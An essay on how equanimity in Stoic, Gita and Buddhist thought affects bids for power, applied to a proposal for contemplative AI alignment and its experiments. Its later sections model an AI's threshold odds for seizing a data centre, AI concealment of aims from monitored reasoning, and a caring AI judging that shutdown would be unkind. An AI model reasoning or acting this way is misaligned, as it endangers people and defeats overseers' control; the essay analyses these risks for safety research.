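Cato explains what the Stoics aim at by describing an archer who does everything he can to aim straight. Aiming straight is the archer's ultimate end, while hitting the mark is something to choose but not, in Cato's terms, to desire. Sellars's *Stoicism and the Art of Archery* discusses a version from Antipater, a later Stoic. The good Stoic's happiness doesn't depend on whether the arrow hits, since a gust of wind can spoil a perfect shot. Some ancient writers therefore classed living well with navigation and medicine, arts in which the outcome depends partly on luck. Cato prefers to compare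 it with acting and dancing, where the performance itself is the goal.

Ancient critics, probably following the sceptic Carneades, put a dilemma to the Stoics. If people need health in order to be virtuous, then health is a good after all. If health is worth pursuing apart from virtue, then the Stoics have two goals instead of one. Klein's *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents* suggests that health and wealth are evidence about what to do. On this reading, Nature usually intends living things to be healthy, so if an act would protect your health, that is a reason to believe it is right, though you may have better evidence against it in a particular case. Pieces of evidence stop conflicting once you know the truth, whereas two goals can still conflict and have to be weighed against each other. Klein offers this as a reconstruction, since the surviving sources don't make the theory fully explicit.

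The Stoic ranking is hard to turn into a utility function. Cato says that the value of virtue differs from other values in kind, not degree, so no amount of health could add up to it. Someone who took this literally would prefer acting well in good health to acting well while ill, and either of these to acting badly in good health. But they would not accept any risk of acting badly in exchange for better health. These preferences violate the continuity axiom, so no utility function fits them exactly.

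We can approximate a Stoic by giving health and wealth a very small weight in the utility function. Even a small preference settles a choice when nothing opposes it, so a Stoic who could become rich without doing anything wrong would, other things being equal, choose to be rich.

### Acting without desire in the Bhagavad Gita

In the *Bhagavad Gita*, part of the Hindu epic *Mahabharata*, Prince Arjuna sees his relatives in the opposing army and tells his charioteer, the god Krishna, to withdraw. Krishna argues that Arjuna has a duty to fight and should do it without attachment to the outcome. In verse 2.38 (*sukha-duḥkhe same kṛtvā*), he tells Arjuna to treat joy and grief, gain and loss, and victory and defeat as equal before going to war. A little later he says that Arjuna has a right to the action but not to its fruits. In the translations of verse 2.48 that bhagavadgita-fyi collects,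 he defines yoga as this evenness of mind in success and failure.

Commentators call this ideal *niṣkāmakarma*, or desireless action. Lehtonen (2019), in *Niṣkāmakarma*, explains why the advice not to desire any results is puzzling. You can't open a window unless it opens, so it makes little sense to intend the action and not its result. Lehtonen borrows the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's distinction between an action's result, such as the open window, and its consequences, such as fresh air or a fly in the room. He suggests that Krishna is telling Arjuna to act out of duty and not for selfish gain, or to concentrate on the doing. Students of Zen archery are similarly told to think about the shot rather than the score.

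Lehtonen uses the prisoner's dilemma to compare two ways of ignoring one's own benefit. Two prisoners can each confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, each gets one year, and if both confess, each gets two. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets three years. A selfish prisoner would confess, because confessing saves him a year whatever the other does. A prisoner who didn't care about the outcome at all could draw lots to decide. A prisoner who cared only about the total number of years would stay silent, because silence always reduces the total by one year. Lehtonen thinks staying silent is closer to what Krishna has in mind. On his reading, a desireless person is dutiful and unselfish but still has purposes.

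Framarin's *Desire and Motivation in Indian Philosophy* (2009) reports that nearly all contemporary scholars think action requires desire, which would make desireless action a contradiction. They conclude that a liberated person lacks only certain desires. Framarin disagrees, arguing in *The Desire You Are Required to Get Rid of* (2006) that action requires a goal but not a desire, so Krishna can forbid every desire without telling Arjuna to do nothing. In *Motivation in the Nyāyasūtra and Brahmasiddhi* (2008), he rejects the view that the prohibition covers only desires that people consciously feel. He draws on a distinction between treating a fact as a reason to act and treating one's own desire as a reason. For example, a sage with a cut hand might bandage it because it is bleeding, not because he wants to.

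Philosophers who think every action requires a desire often use "desire" to mean little more than a disposition to bring something about, and goals in Framarin's sense may well qualify. The dispute hardly matters for predicting what Arjuna will do, since goals can give him a utility function just as desires can.

### What equanimity does to the threshold

The effect of equanimity on a bid for power depends on what equanimity changes. Suppose an official who could plot to seize the throne assigns a utility of 0 to exile, which would follow failure, 0.5 to his present office and 1 to the throne. His threshold probability, the chance of success above which plotting has the higher expected utility, is therefore 0.5. The table shows this threshold under several interpretations of equanimity.

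| What equanimity changes | Failure | Present office | Success | When he prefers to plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Above a 50% chance of success |
| Only his feelings | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Above 50% |
| He stops wanting status but still loves gardening | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Never |
| He stops wanting status but still wants to feed the poor | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Above 10% |
| He values only good conduct, and thinks plotting is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | Never |
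| He values only good conduct, and thinks plotting is his duty | 1 | 0 | 1 | Whatever the odds |
| Gain and loss become equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No preference |

Some passages can be read as being about feelings alone. The person described in *Bhagavad Gita* 2.57 doesn't rejoice at good things or lament bad ones, and Cicero's Cato says that the wise are free from sorrow, fear, lust and delight. An official who becomes like this may still rank exile, office and the throne exactly as he did before. Then, as with Bob and Bob*, the change in feeling doesn't affect his choices, and he will plot for the throne at the same odds of success.

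But the feelings may be part of what he wants. Suppose 0.2 of the throne's utility came from the elation of winning it. Without the elation, success has a utility of 0.8 and the threshold rises to 0.625. But equanimity also removes the misery of exile. If that raises the utility of failure by 0.2, the threshold falls back to 0.5.

Calm could make a fallible person more dangerous. Under the softmax rule, someone who prefers plotting by one unit of utility will plot 73 per cent of the time if their choices have a precision of 1. If greater calm triples that precision, they will plot 95 per cent of the time.

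Equanimity might instead remove particular desires, as Buddhists hope to remove craving. Two officials in the table start with a threshold of 0.5 and then stop wanting status. One loves gardening, which he can do as well in office as on the throne but not in exile, so once he stops caring about status he has nothing to gain from the throne. The other wants to feed the poor, and could feed ten times as many as king. His office had given him nearly all the status he wanted, and fear of losing it held him back. When he stops wanting status, his threshold drops to 0.1. Dropping a desire makes a person less likely to gamble for power only if their remaining aims need little of it.

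A person who, like the archer, values only conduct, not results, gains nothing from controlling results for their own sake. An official who thinks that treason is wrong won't attempt it even if it is certain to succeed. If he thinks he has a duty to overthrow a tyrant, he will try whatever the odds, because he values a failed attempt as much as a successful one. Stoic ethics could support either belief. Cato thinks that the wise man should want to take part in government, and that gifted people feel an impulse to protect the human race, as bulls defend their calves against lions. He also says that hurting anyone is foreign to the wise man's nature. Interpreters of the Gita disagree about whether it makes results irrelevant. Lehtonen notes in *The ethical dilemma in the Bhagavadgītā* that some think Krishna's rules of conduct serve two valuable consequences, liberation and the common good.

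Any description of the archer's conduct also has to mention the target. If shooting well means always picking the option most likely to hit, the only difference between him and an archer who cares only about hitting is that he won't mind missing. Both will make the same choices, including picking up a better bow if there is one.

A person who wants to do as many good deeds as possible also has a reason to live longer and to stop anyone from interfering, like the machine whose goal was many days of stillness. The Stoics avoided this problem by denying that virtue comes in degrees. Cato says that the wise can be called happy without waiting for any period of time, so a longer life would not make them happier.

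Taken literally, verse 2.38 of the Gita goes further and treats gain and loss as equal in value. An official who valued them equally would neither want the throne nor fear exile, so something else would have to determine whether he plots to take the throne. For Arjuna, the deciding factor is duty, and Krishna tells him to treat victory and defeat as equal in order to overcome his reluctance to fight.

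In the less literal reading given by the commentary accompanying verse 2.38, Arjuna should keep his mind steady in pleasure and pain, give up any wish for a reward such as heaven, and fight because it is his duty. Only his own gains and losses drop out of the decision, so they no longer weigh against his other aims. If the official keeps a slight wish to see a better king, worth 0.01 if the plot succeeds and nothing otherwise, he will plot even if the chance of success is one in a million, because his own losses no longer count.

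If every outcome really became equal for the official, including those of doing and neglecting his duty, his utility function would be constant. Cato's reply to Aristo would then apply, because the official would have no reason even to run his office.

### What meditators report

Some meditators say that equanimity weakens the urge to make the world as good as possible. One describes feeling, halfway through a ten-day retreat, that nothing needed to change. Images of friends dying horribly came up, and the meditator watched them without distress. Ranking states of the world as better or worse no longer seemed to make much sense.

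Such reports are good evidence about feelings but much weaker evidence about preferences, because a warm, well-fed person sitting on a cushion has almost nothing to decide. If a friend had cried out in the next room, the meditator might have got up at once. The meditator also preferred the state to bliss, which is itself a preference. Afterwards, the meditator still wished for more beings to be free from suffering, though the project felt "less tight".

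These reports fit a change in feelings that leaves people's preference ranking unchanged. They also fit people becoming indifferent between their options for an hour and then regaining their preferences. Even honest descriptions of how the state feels can't tell us which happened. We would need to know what people choose while in the state, and what they would give up for it.

### The bodhisattva

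The ideal figure of Mahayana Buddhism is the bodhisattva, who vows to free all beings from suffering, however many lifetimes it takes. The bodhisattva has no craving, or is on the way to having none, and cultivates equanimity, yet pursues an extremely ambitious aim. The Buddhist writer Dubois describes the bodhisattva's compassion as universal and concludes that equanimity can't be the same as indifference.

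Suppose a bodhisattva values each being's liberation as much as the last and cares about nothing else. She can expect to free a thousand beings by teaching. She could free a million if she ruled the world, but would free none if she tried to seize it and failed. She would therefore try if her chance of success were above 0.001 (1,000 divided by 1,000,000). A greedy man who wants only money, and already has nearly as much as he could enjoy, might have a threshold of 0.99. The bodhisattva would accept far worse odds than he would, even though she doesn't want to own anything and would take no pride in ruling.

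A Buddhist could reply that ruling the world is a poor way to free anyone. Buddhists traditionally cultivate equanimity by reflecting that all beings are the owners of their deeds and that nobody else can make their choices for them, so a queen can't give up craving on her subjects' behalf. If ruling the world would let the bodhisattva free only 1,050 beings, her threshold rises to about 0.95. A takeover would also hurt people she has vowed to help, and Buddhist precepts against killing, stealing and lying would rule out most ways of seizing power.

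These are good reasons for her not to try, but they come from her compassion, her rules of conduct and her beliefs about how liberation works. If she became convinced that she could take over without hurting or deceiving anyone, and that doing so would liberate a million beings, her lack of craving would give her no reason to hold back.

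## Equanimity as a design for AI systems

Some researchers want to build AI systems with something like the bodhisattva's compassion and freedom from craving. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) argue that rules enforced from outside will fail once AIs can outwit the people enforcing them. They propose using four principles from Buddhism to build good conduct into an AI's understanding of the world instead.

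| Principle | What the AI would do | Why it should seek less power |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Monitor its own reasoning and subgoals | It would notice a plan to grab power early and correct it |
| Emptiness | Treat its beliefs and goals as provisional | It would have no permanent self or fixed goal to protect |
| Non-duality | Treat the line between itself and others as a convention | It would see nobody as a rival to exploit |
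| Boundless care | Try to relieve the suffering of all beings | It would care about anyone its plans might hurt |

They give the example of a climber so obsessed with reaching the top of Everest that he steps over an injured climber. They think that if he were fully aware of the person in front of him, he couldn't dismiss that person's needs so easily.

Mindfulness doesn't change what an agent wants. An AI could notice that it is planning to seize a data centre and approve, because the plan serves its goals. In Laukkonen and colleagues' design, the monitor checks subgoals against ethical constraints, so the protection comes from the constraints. These work like Carlsmith's inhibitions, and the monitor makes the AI less likely to overlook them.

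Non-duality could make an AI safer or more dangerous. An AI that regards other people's suffering as its own has a reason not to cause it. But people usually feel freer to make decisions about themselves than about others. A man with a gangrenous toe can decide to have it removed, but he would need permission to remove anyone else's. An AI that regarded humanity as part of itself might not think it needed people's permission to make such decisions about them.

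### Holding goals lightly

Emptiness is the principle closest to having weak desires. Laukkonen and colleagues describe it using active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction is wrong, the agent can either revise its beliefs or act to make the prediction come true. Goals are also a kind of prediction. Someone who wants to be warm expects to be warm, and lights a fire if they aren't. In this theory, priors are the expectations an agent starts with, and their precision is how confident the agent is in them.

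To loosen an AI's grip on its goals, Laukkonen and colleagues would lower the precision of its most abstract priors. Let p(s) be the prior probability of a state s, and p(o|s) the probability of observing o in that state. The agent picks the beliefs q(s) that minimise

F = Σ q(s)·log[q(s) / (p(o|s)·p(s)^α)]

This sum is smallest when q(s) is proportional to p(o|s)·p(s)^α. If α is 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence, and a smaller α gives the prior less weight. Suppose an AI is 90 per cent sure that its user likes short answers, and then sees a reaction that is four times as likely if the user doesn't like them. It would then be 69 per cent sure with α at 1, but 43 per cent sure with α at 0.5.

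Being ready to revise a goal is different from caring little about it, and can even make power more attractive. Suppose an AI can produce only apples now, but could produce apples or pears if it had more power. If it is certain that only apples matter, its present situation is worth 1 and power would add nothing. If it instead thinks there is an even chance that it will learn tomorrow that only pears matter, its present situation is worth 0.5, while power is still worth 1 because the AI could produce whichever fruit turned out to matter. If a failed bid for power is worth 0, the threshold chance of success at which a bid becomes worthwhile falls from 1 to 0.5.

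An AI that expected to learn what matters from people would have a reason to leave them free to teach it. If it instead expected to work out the answer by itself, it would have a reason to gain power to keep its options open, and people's opinions would not give it a reason to hold back.

Emptiness also applies to prohibitions. In one clause for an AI's constitution, a written set of principles used in training, Laukkonen and colleagues tell the AI to treat all directives as "contextually sensitive guidelines rather than fixed imperatives". An AI that holds its goals lightly may gain less from power, but if it also holds its rules against lying and violence lightly, it has less to stop it. For example, suppose emptiness halved the inhibited AI's dislike of lies and violence, which had raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, and changed nothing else. Its threshold would then be 0.65.

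For current language models, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest simpler methods, such as telling a model to question its assumptions or sampling several answers at a higher temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely outputs more common, including bad ones. If a harmful action scores 7 points below the only alternative, the model picks it about once in 1,100 tries at a temperature of 1, and about once in 34 at a temperature of 2. Sampling at a higher temperature may be fine for drafts that something else will check, but not for actions.

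### A scale for weak preferences

In active inference, unlike expected-utility theory, it makes sense to say that all of an agent's preferences are weak. An active-inference agent evaluates a plan by adding together two quantities:

value of a plan = average of log₂ p(o) + expected information gain

Here p(o) is the probability that the agent's preferences assign to an outcome o. Outcomes the agent likes have a high probability because its preferences are represented as expectations. The second term is how much the agent expects to learn about the world. Both terms are in bits, and one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

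Measuring preferences in bits gives them the unit that expected-utility theory lacks. If we raise all the preference probabilities to the power of 1/1,000 and rescale them to add up to one, the differences in the first term shrink to a thousandth, just as if we had divided the agent's utilities by a thousand. But the second term stays the same, so the agent now cares a thousand times less about its goals relative to information.

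Suppose an AI prefers doing its job to neglecting it by 20 bits, which means its preferences make doing the job about a million times as probable as neglecting it. While it works, it will also learn the answer to one yes-or-no question. It could instead try to take over a data centre, which would let it answer 100 such questions. A failed attempt would teach it nothing, and the job wouldn't get done whether or not the attempt succeeded. If we count neglecting the job and learning nothing as 0, we can apply the usual formula for the threshold.

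| Preference for doing the job | Value of doing the job | Value of a successful takeover | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 21 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 10 bits | 11 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 bits | 1.02 | 100 | 0.0102 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

As its preference weakens, the AI becomes willing to attempt to take over the data centre at much worse odds, because the preference had kept it at work. The change is continuous down to zero, so an AI with a very faint preference behaves almost exactly like one with none. Both attempt the takeover if their chance of success is better than about one in a hundred.

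Weakening a preference has the opposite effect if the preference is for something only the takeover would provide. If the AI valued such a thing at 20 bits, a successful takeover would be worth 120 bits and the threshold would be about 0.008. Removing that desire raises the threshold only to 0.01, because the AI is still curious.

In expected-utility terms, we can count what the agent knows as part of the outcome, which makes its curiosity one more preference. An active-inference agent whose other preferences are flat therefore still prefers to learn more, and computers, sensors and access to other people's files all help it do that. A designer could also give information less weight, but if the information and preference terms shrink by the same factor, the agent's choices stay the same.

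Laukkonen and colleagues suggest teaching an AI emptiness through the Buddhist idea that everything is impermanent, which they translate as a belief that the world is volatile. An agent with this belief gives more weight to new evidence, because old evidence soon goes out of date. Its curiosity might run out once it had learned everything it could, but in a world that keeps changing, there would always be more to learn.

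### Safer answers, or kinder ones?

Laukkonen and colleagues tested their principles by adding them to prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts that might lead a model to say something harmful, in categories such as violent crime, self-harm, hate speech and defamation. GPT-4o answered every prompt under seven conditions, and a second copy of the model scored each answer out of 100.

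| Condition | What the prompt added | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | Treat goals, beliefs and directives as provisional | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation | First write about your biases and possible harms, then answer | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | Watch for biases and harmful impulses, and correct them | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | Remember that everyone's well-being is interdependent | 71.3 |
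| Boundless care | Put the relief of suffering first | 71.6 |
| All four principles | A combination of the above | 74.7 |

The combined prompt raised the average by 15.3 points. Cohen's d, the usual measure of such an effect, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Here the spread was about 16 points, so d was 0.96. If the scores follow bell curves, a random answer given with the combined prompt will score higher than a random answer given without it about three times in four.

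Emptiness, the principle meant to loosen fixed goals, had the smallest effect when prompted on its own (d ≈ 0.33), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The analysis treated the seven sets of answers as if they came from unrelated requests. Comparing answers to the same request might have detected a smaller effect.

The scores also depend heavily on tone. The grader's instructions gave harmfulness 20 per cent of the weight, and wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance a combined 40 per cent. If the grader followed those weights, an average rise of 38 points on these three criteria would account for the whole improvement, even if the answers were no less harmful. For example, when asked for help with cheating on a test, the model refused with both prompts. With the standard prompt, it replied that it couldn't assist. With the prompt about boundless care, it refused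 more kindly, sympathising, advising against cheating and suggesting asking the teacher for help.

Sometimes the contemplative prompts changed the advice itself. When asked for the easiest way to attack someone's moral character, the model with the standard prompt recommended highlighting the person's unethical behaviour, but warned against doing so without good evidence. With the combined prompt, it recommended an open and respectful conversation instead. These prompts could therefore make the model less likely to help with a dubious request, as well as gentler.

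We can't tell how much of this was due to the Buddhist ideas. The prompts also included instructions to be careful about harm, admit uncertainty and show compassion, all of which the grader rewarded. A fairer comparison would have included an ordinary prompt of the same length with a request for a careful, kind answer. None of the requests gave the model a chance to gain power for itself, so the results don't show whether it would have taken one.

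### Cooperating with a defector

A later version of Laukkonen and colleagues' paper added a test on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Contemplative Agent Rules*, a collection of prompts and code by the independent developer shimo4228, reports that the contemplative prompt increased cooperation with an effect size of d > 7. The model played ten rounds at a temperature of 0.5 against opponents that always cooperated, always defected or mixed the two.

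d is the change in behaviour divided by the spread of the results, so a modest change can produce a d of 7 if the results vary little. If a model cooperates in almost exactly 50 per cent of rounds each time it plays, and a new prompt raises this to 57 per cent, a spread of one percentage point is enough. In the developer's own attempt to repeat the test, a small model called Qwen 3.5 played against a constant defector and cooperated in 5 per cent of rounds without the contemplative prompt and 95 per cent with it. Each condition had only two games of ten rounds, so the model must have cooperated in none of the rounds in one game and one in the other without the prompt, and in nine and ten with it. The spread is about 7 points, so d is 90 / 7.07, or 12.7. The change in behaviour was large, but d is this high because the two games in each condition were nearly identical.

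The same developer ran a different version of the experiment for *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, by Shimo, with a shorter contemplative prompt and 20 rounds against each opponent. If both players cooperate in a round, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. This table shows how often three models cooperated with an opponent that always defected.

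| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Final score with the prompt, model to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 5% | 95% | 1 to 96 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 10% | 20% | 16 to 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 25% | 15 to 40 |

Shimo suspects that cleverer models are harder to influence with ethical prompts. But each model played each opponent only once per condition, and the same Qwen 3.5 cooperated with a constant defector 95 per cent of the time in the other experiment. The prompt and the rules of play also differed between the experiments, and they may matter more than how clever the model is.

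A model that cooperates more takes fewer points from its opponent, which could be a sign that it would take less power from people. But it could cooperate because it values the opponent's points, because it doesn't care about points, or because the prompt told it to be nice. Researchers could measure how much the Buddhist ideas contribute by comparing them with plainer instructions, such as those in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025), which studied whether GPT-3.5 could act on prompts to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish in economic games.

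The game also has only two moves, so the model can't rewrite the rules, take control of the scoring or stop the other player from defecting, all of which would be closer to seeking power. Unconditional cooperation also isn't always safe. When Qwen 2.5 lost by 96 points to 1, it gave its opponent nearly all the points the opponent could have won. If the opponent were an AI trying to gain power, a model like this would help it.

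### Why calm might change a fallible agent

*Engineering Compassion*, Sullberg's essay on Buddhism and AI, gives machine equanimity a more specific meaning. Sullberg defines stress as the gap between an agent's goals and its situation. An equanimous system registers stress and may act to relieve it, but its stability doesn't depend on succeeding. A good nurse is a little like this. She wants her patient's pain to stop, but her distress at watching it doesn't drive her to give a dangerous dose of morphine.

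An ideal expected-utility maximiser would gain nothing from equanimity. It already considers every option and gives each possible result the right probability, so equanimity would not change its choices unless it changed its utilities. Real agents make mistakes, some of which may depend on how badly they want something or how distressed they are.

Wishful thinking is one such mistake. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that people can reason their way to whatever conclusion they want, and that an AI which reasons at length before answering could do the same. Suppose an AI will try to take over a data centre only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50 per cent, and its real chance is 40 per cent. If it wants the data centre so badly that it estimates its chance at 60 per cent, it will try. A calmer AI with the same goals would estimate its chance correctly and not try. But calm can also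 remove excessive fear. If the real chance is 60 per cent and a frightened AI estimates it at 40 per cent, calming it down will lead it to try.

Distress may also make an agent consider fewer options. A programmer about to miss a deadline might delete a failing test because they didn't think to ask for another day, even though they may well have preferred that. If something similar happens in AI systems, calm could prevent bad behaviour without changing any preference, but only if the agent already prefers an honest option to the dishonest one. If an AI considers all its options and still prefers to seize a data centre, calm will probably help it plan the seizure better.

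Laukkonen and colleagues propose detecting prompts that raise the level of anxiety a language model reports, and using mindfulness exercises to lower it. They cite research by Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues on such exercises. However, a model's reports about its anxiety don't show whether the exercises also change its behavior. Researchers could test this by giving a model a task that keeps going wrong, offering it access it isn't supposed to have, and counting how often it takes the access with and without the exercises.

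### Calm on the surface

An AI trained to be calm may only learn to sound calm. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce introspective-sounding text without any insight behind it, and that companies might call an AI "mindful" to improve their image. They reply that an AI doesn't need to experience emptiness or compassion, as long as something in it serves the same function. This is reasonable if the concern is power-seeking, since an AI that feels nothing but never seizes power is safe enough in that respect. But the evidence then has to come from how the AI behaves when seizing power would help it.

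Training could also teach an AI to conceal what it wants. Laukkonen and colleagues propose, among other things, rewarding a model for showing the four principles in its written reasoning and penalising selfish steps. The model could become less selfish in response, or it could keep the same aims and stop writing them down. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that models may learn to disguise their reasoning, and say that rewards need to reflect the principles authentically, but the written reasoning can be identical in both cases.

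Concealment would also undermine other safety measures. Redwood Research's plan for satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences depends on knowing what they are. An AI trained to say that it is content with whatever happens might not tell its developers about a preference they could easily have met. If it still acted on that preference, people would have lost an early warning and a chance to make a deal with it.

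Boundless care raises a different problem because it is an ambitious aim. Like the bodhisattva, an AI that wants to relieve all suffering could do much more with control of the world than without it. One of the prompts instructs the model to let its compassion grow with its capabilities, so a more powerful AI would also want to do more. The AI would also lack several things that might restrain an ambitious agent. It would never run out of beings to help, it would treat rules flexibly, and concern for its own survival would do little to make it fear failure.

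A caring AI would also be reluctant to take over, since even a bloodless takeover would make many people suffer by taking away their freedom. Sullberg considers the worry that such an AI could become paternalistic, and answers that true compassion responds to each situation and leaves people freer, without imposing a fixed picture of the good life. But if the AI and the people it cares for disagree about what would make them freer, someone has to make the final decision. Laukkonen and colleagues want the AI to behave well even without outside enforcement, and they imagine an AI that might not see itself as the property of any company or country. Such an AI could conclude that letting people shut it down would be unkind to everyone it might have helped.

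A more modest kind of care would avoid much of this. The climber who stops for an injured stranger needs to care only about the person in front of him. An AI that cared about the people it was working with today would gain little from a plan to rule the world in ten years. Laukkonen and colleagues praise this attention to the present, but they also want benevolent goals to cover as many scales of space and time as possible, and a goal that broad makes the ten-year plan valuable again.
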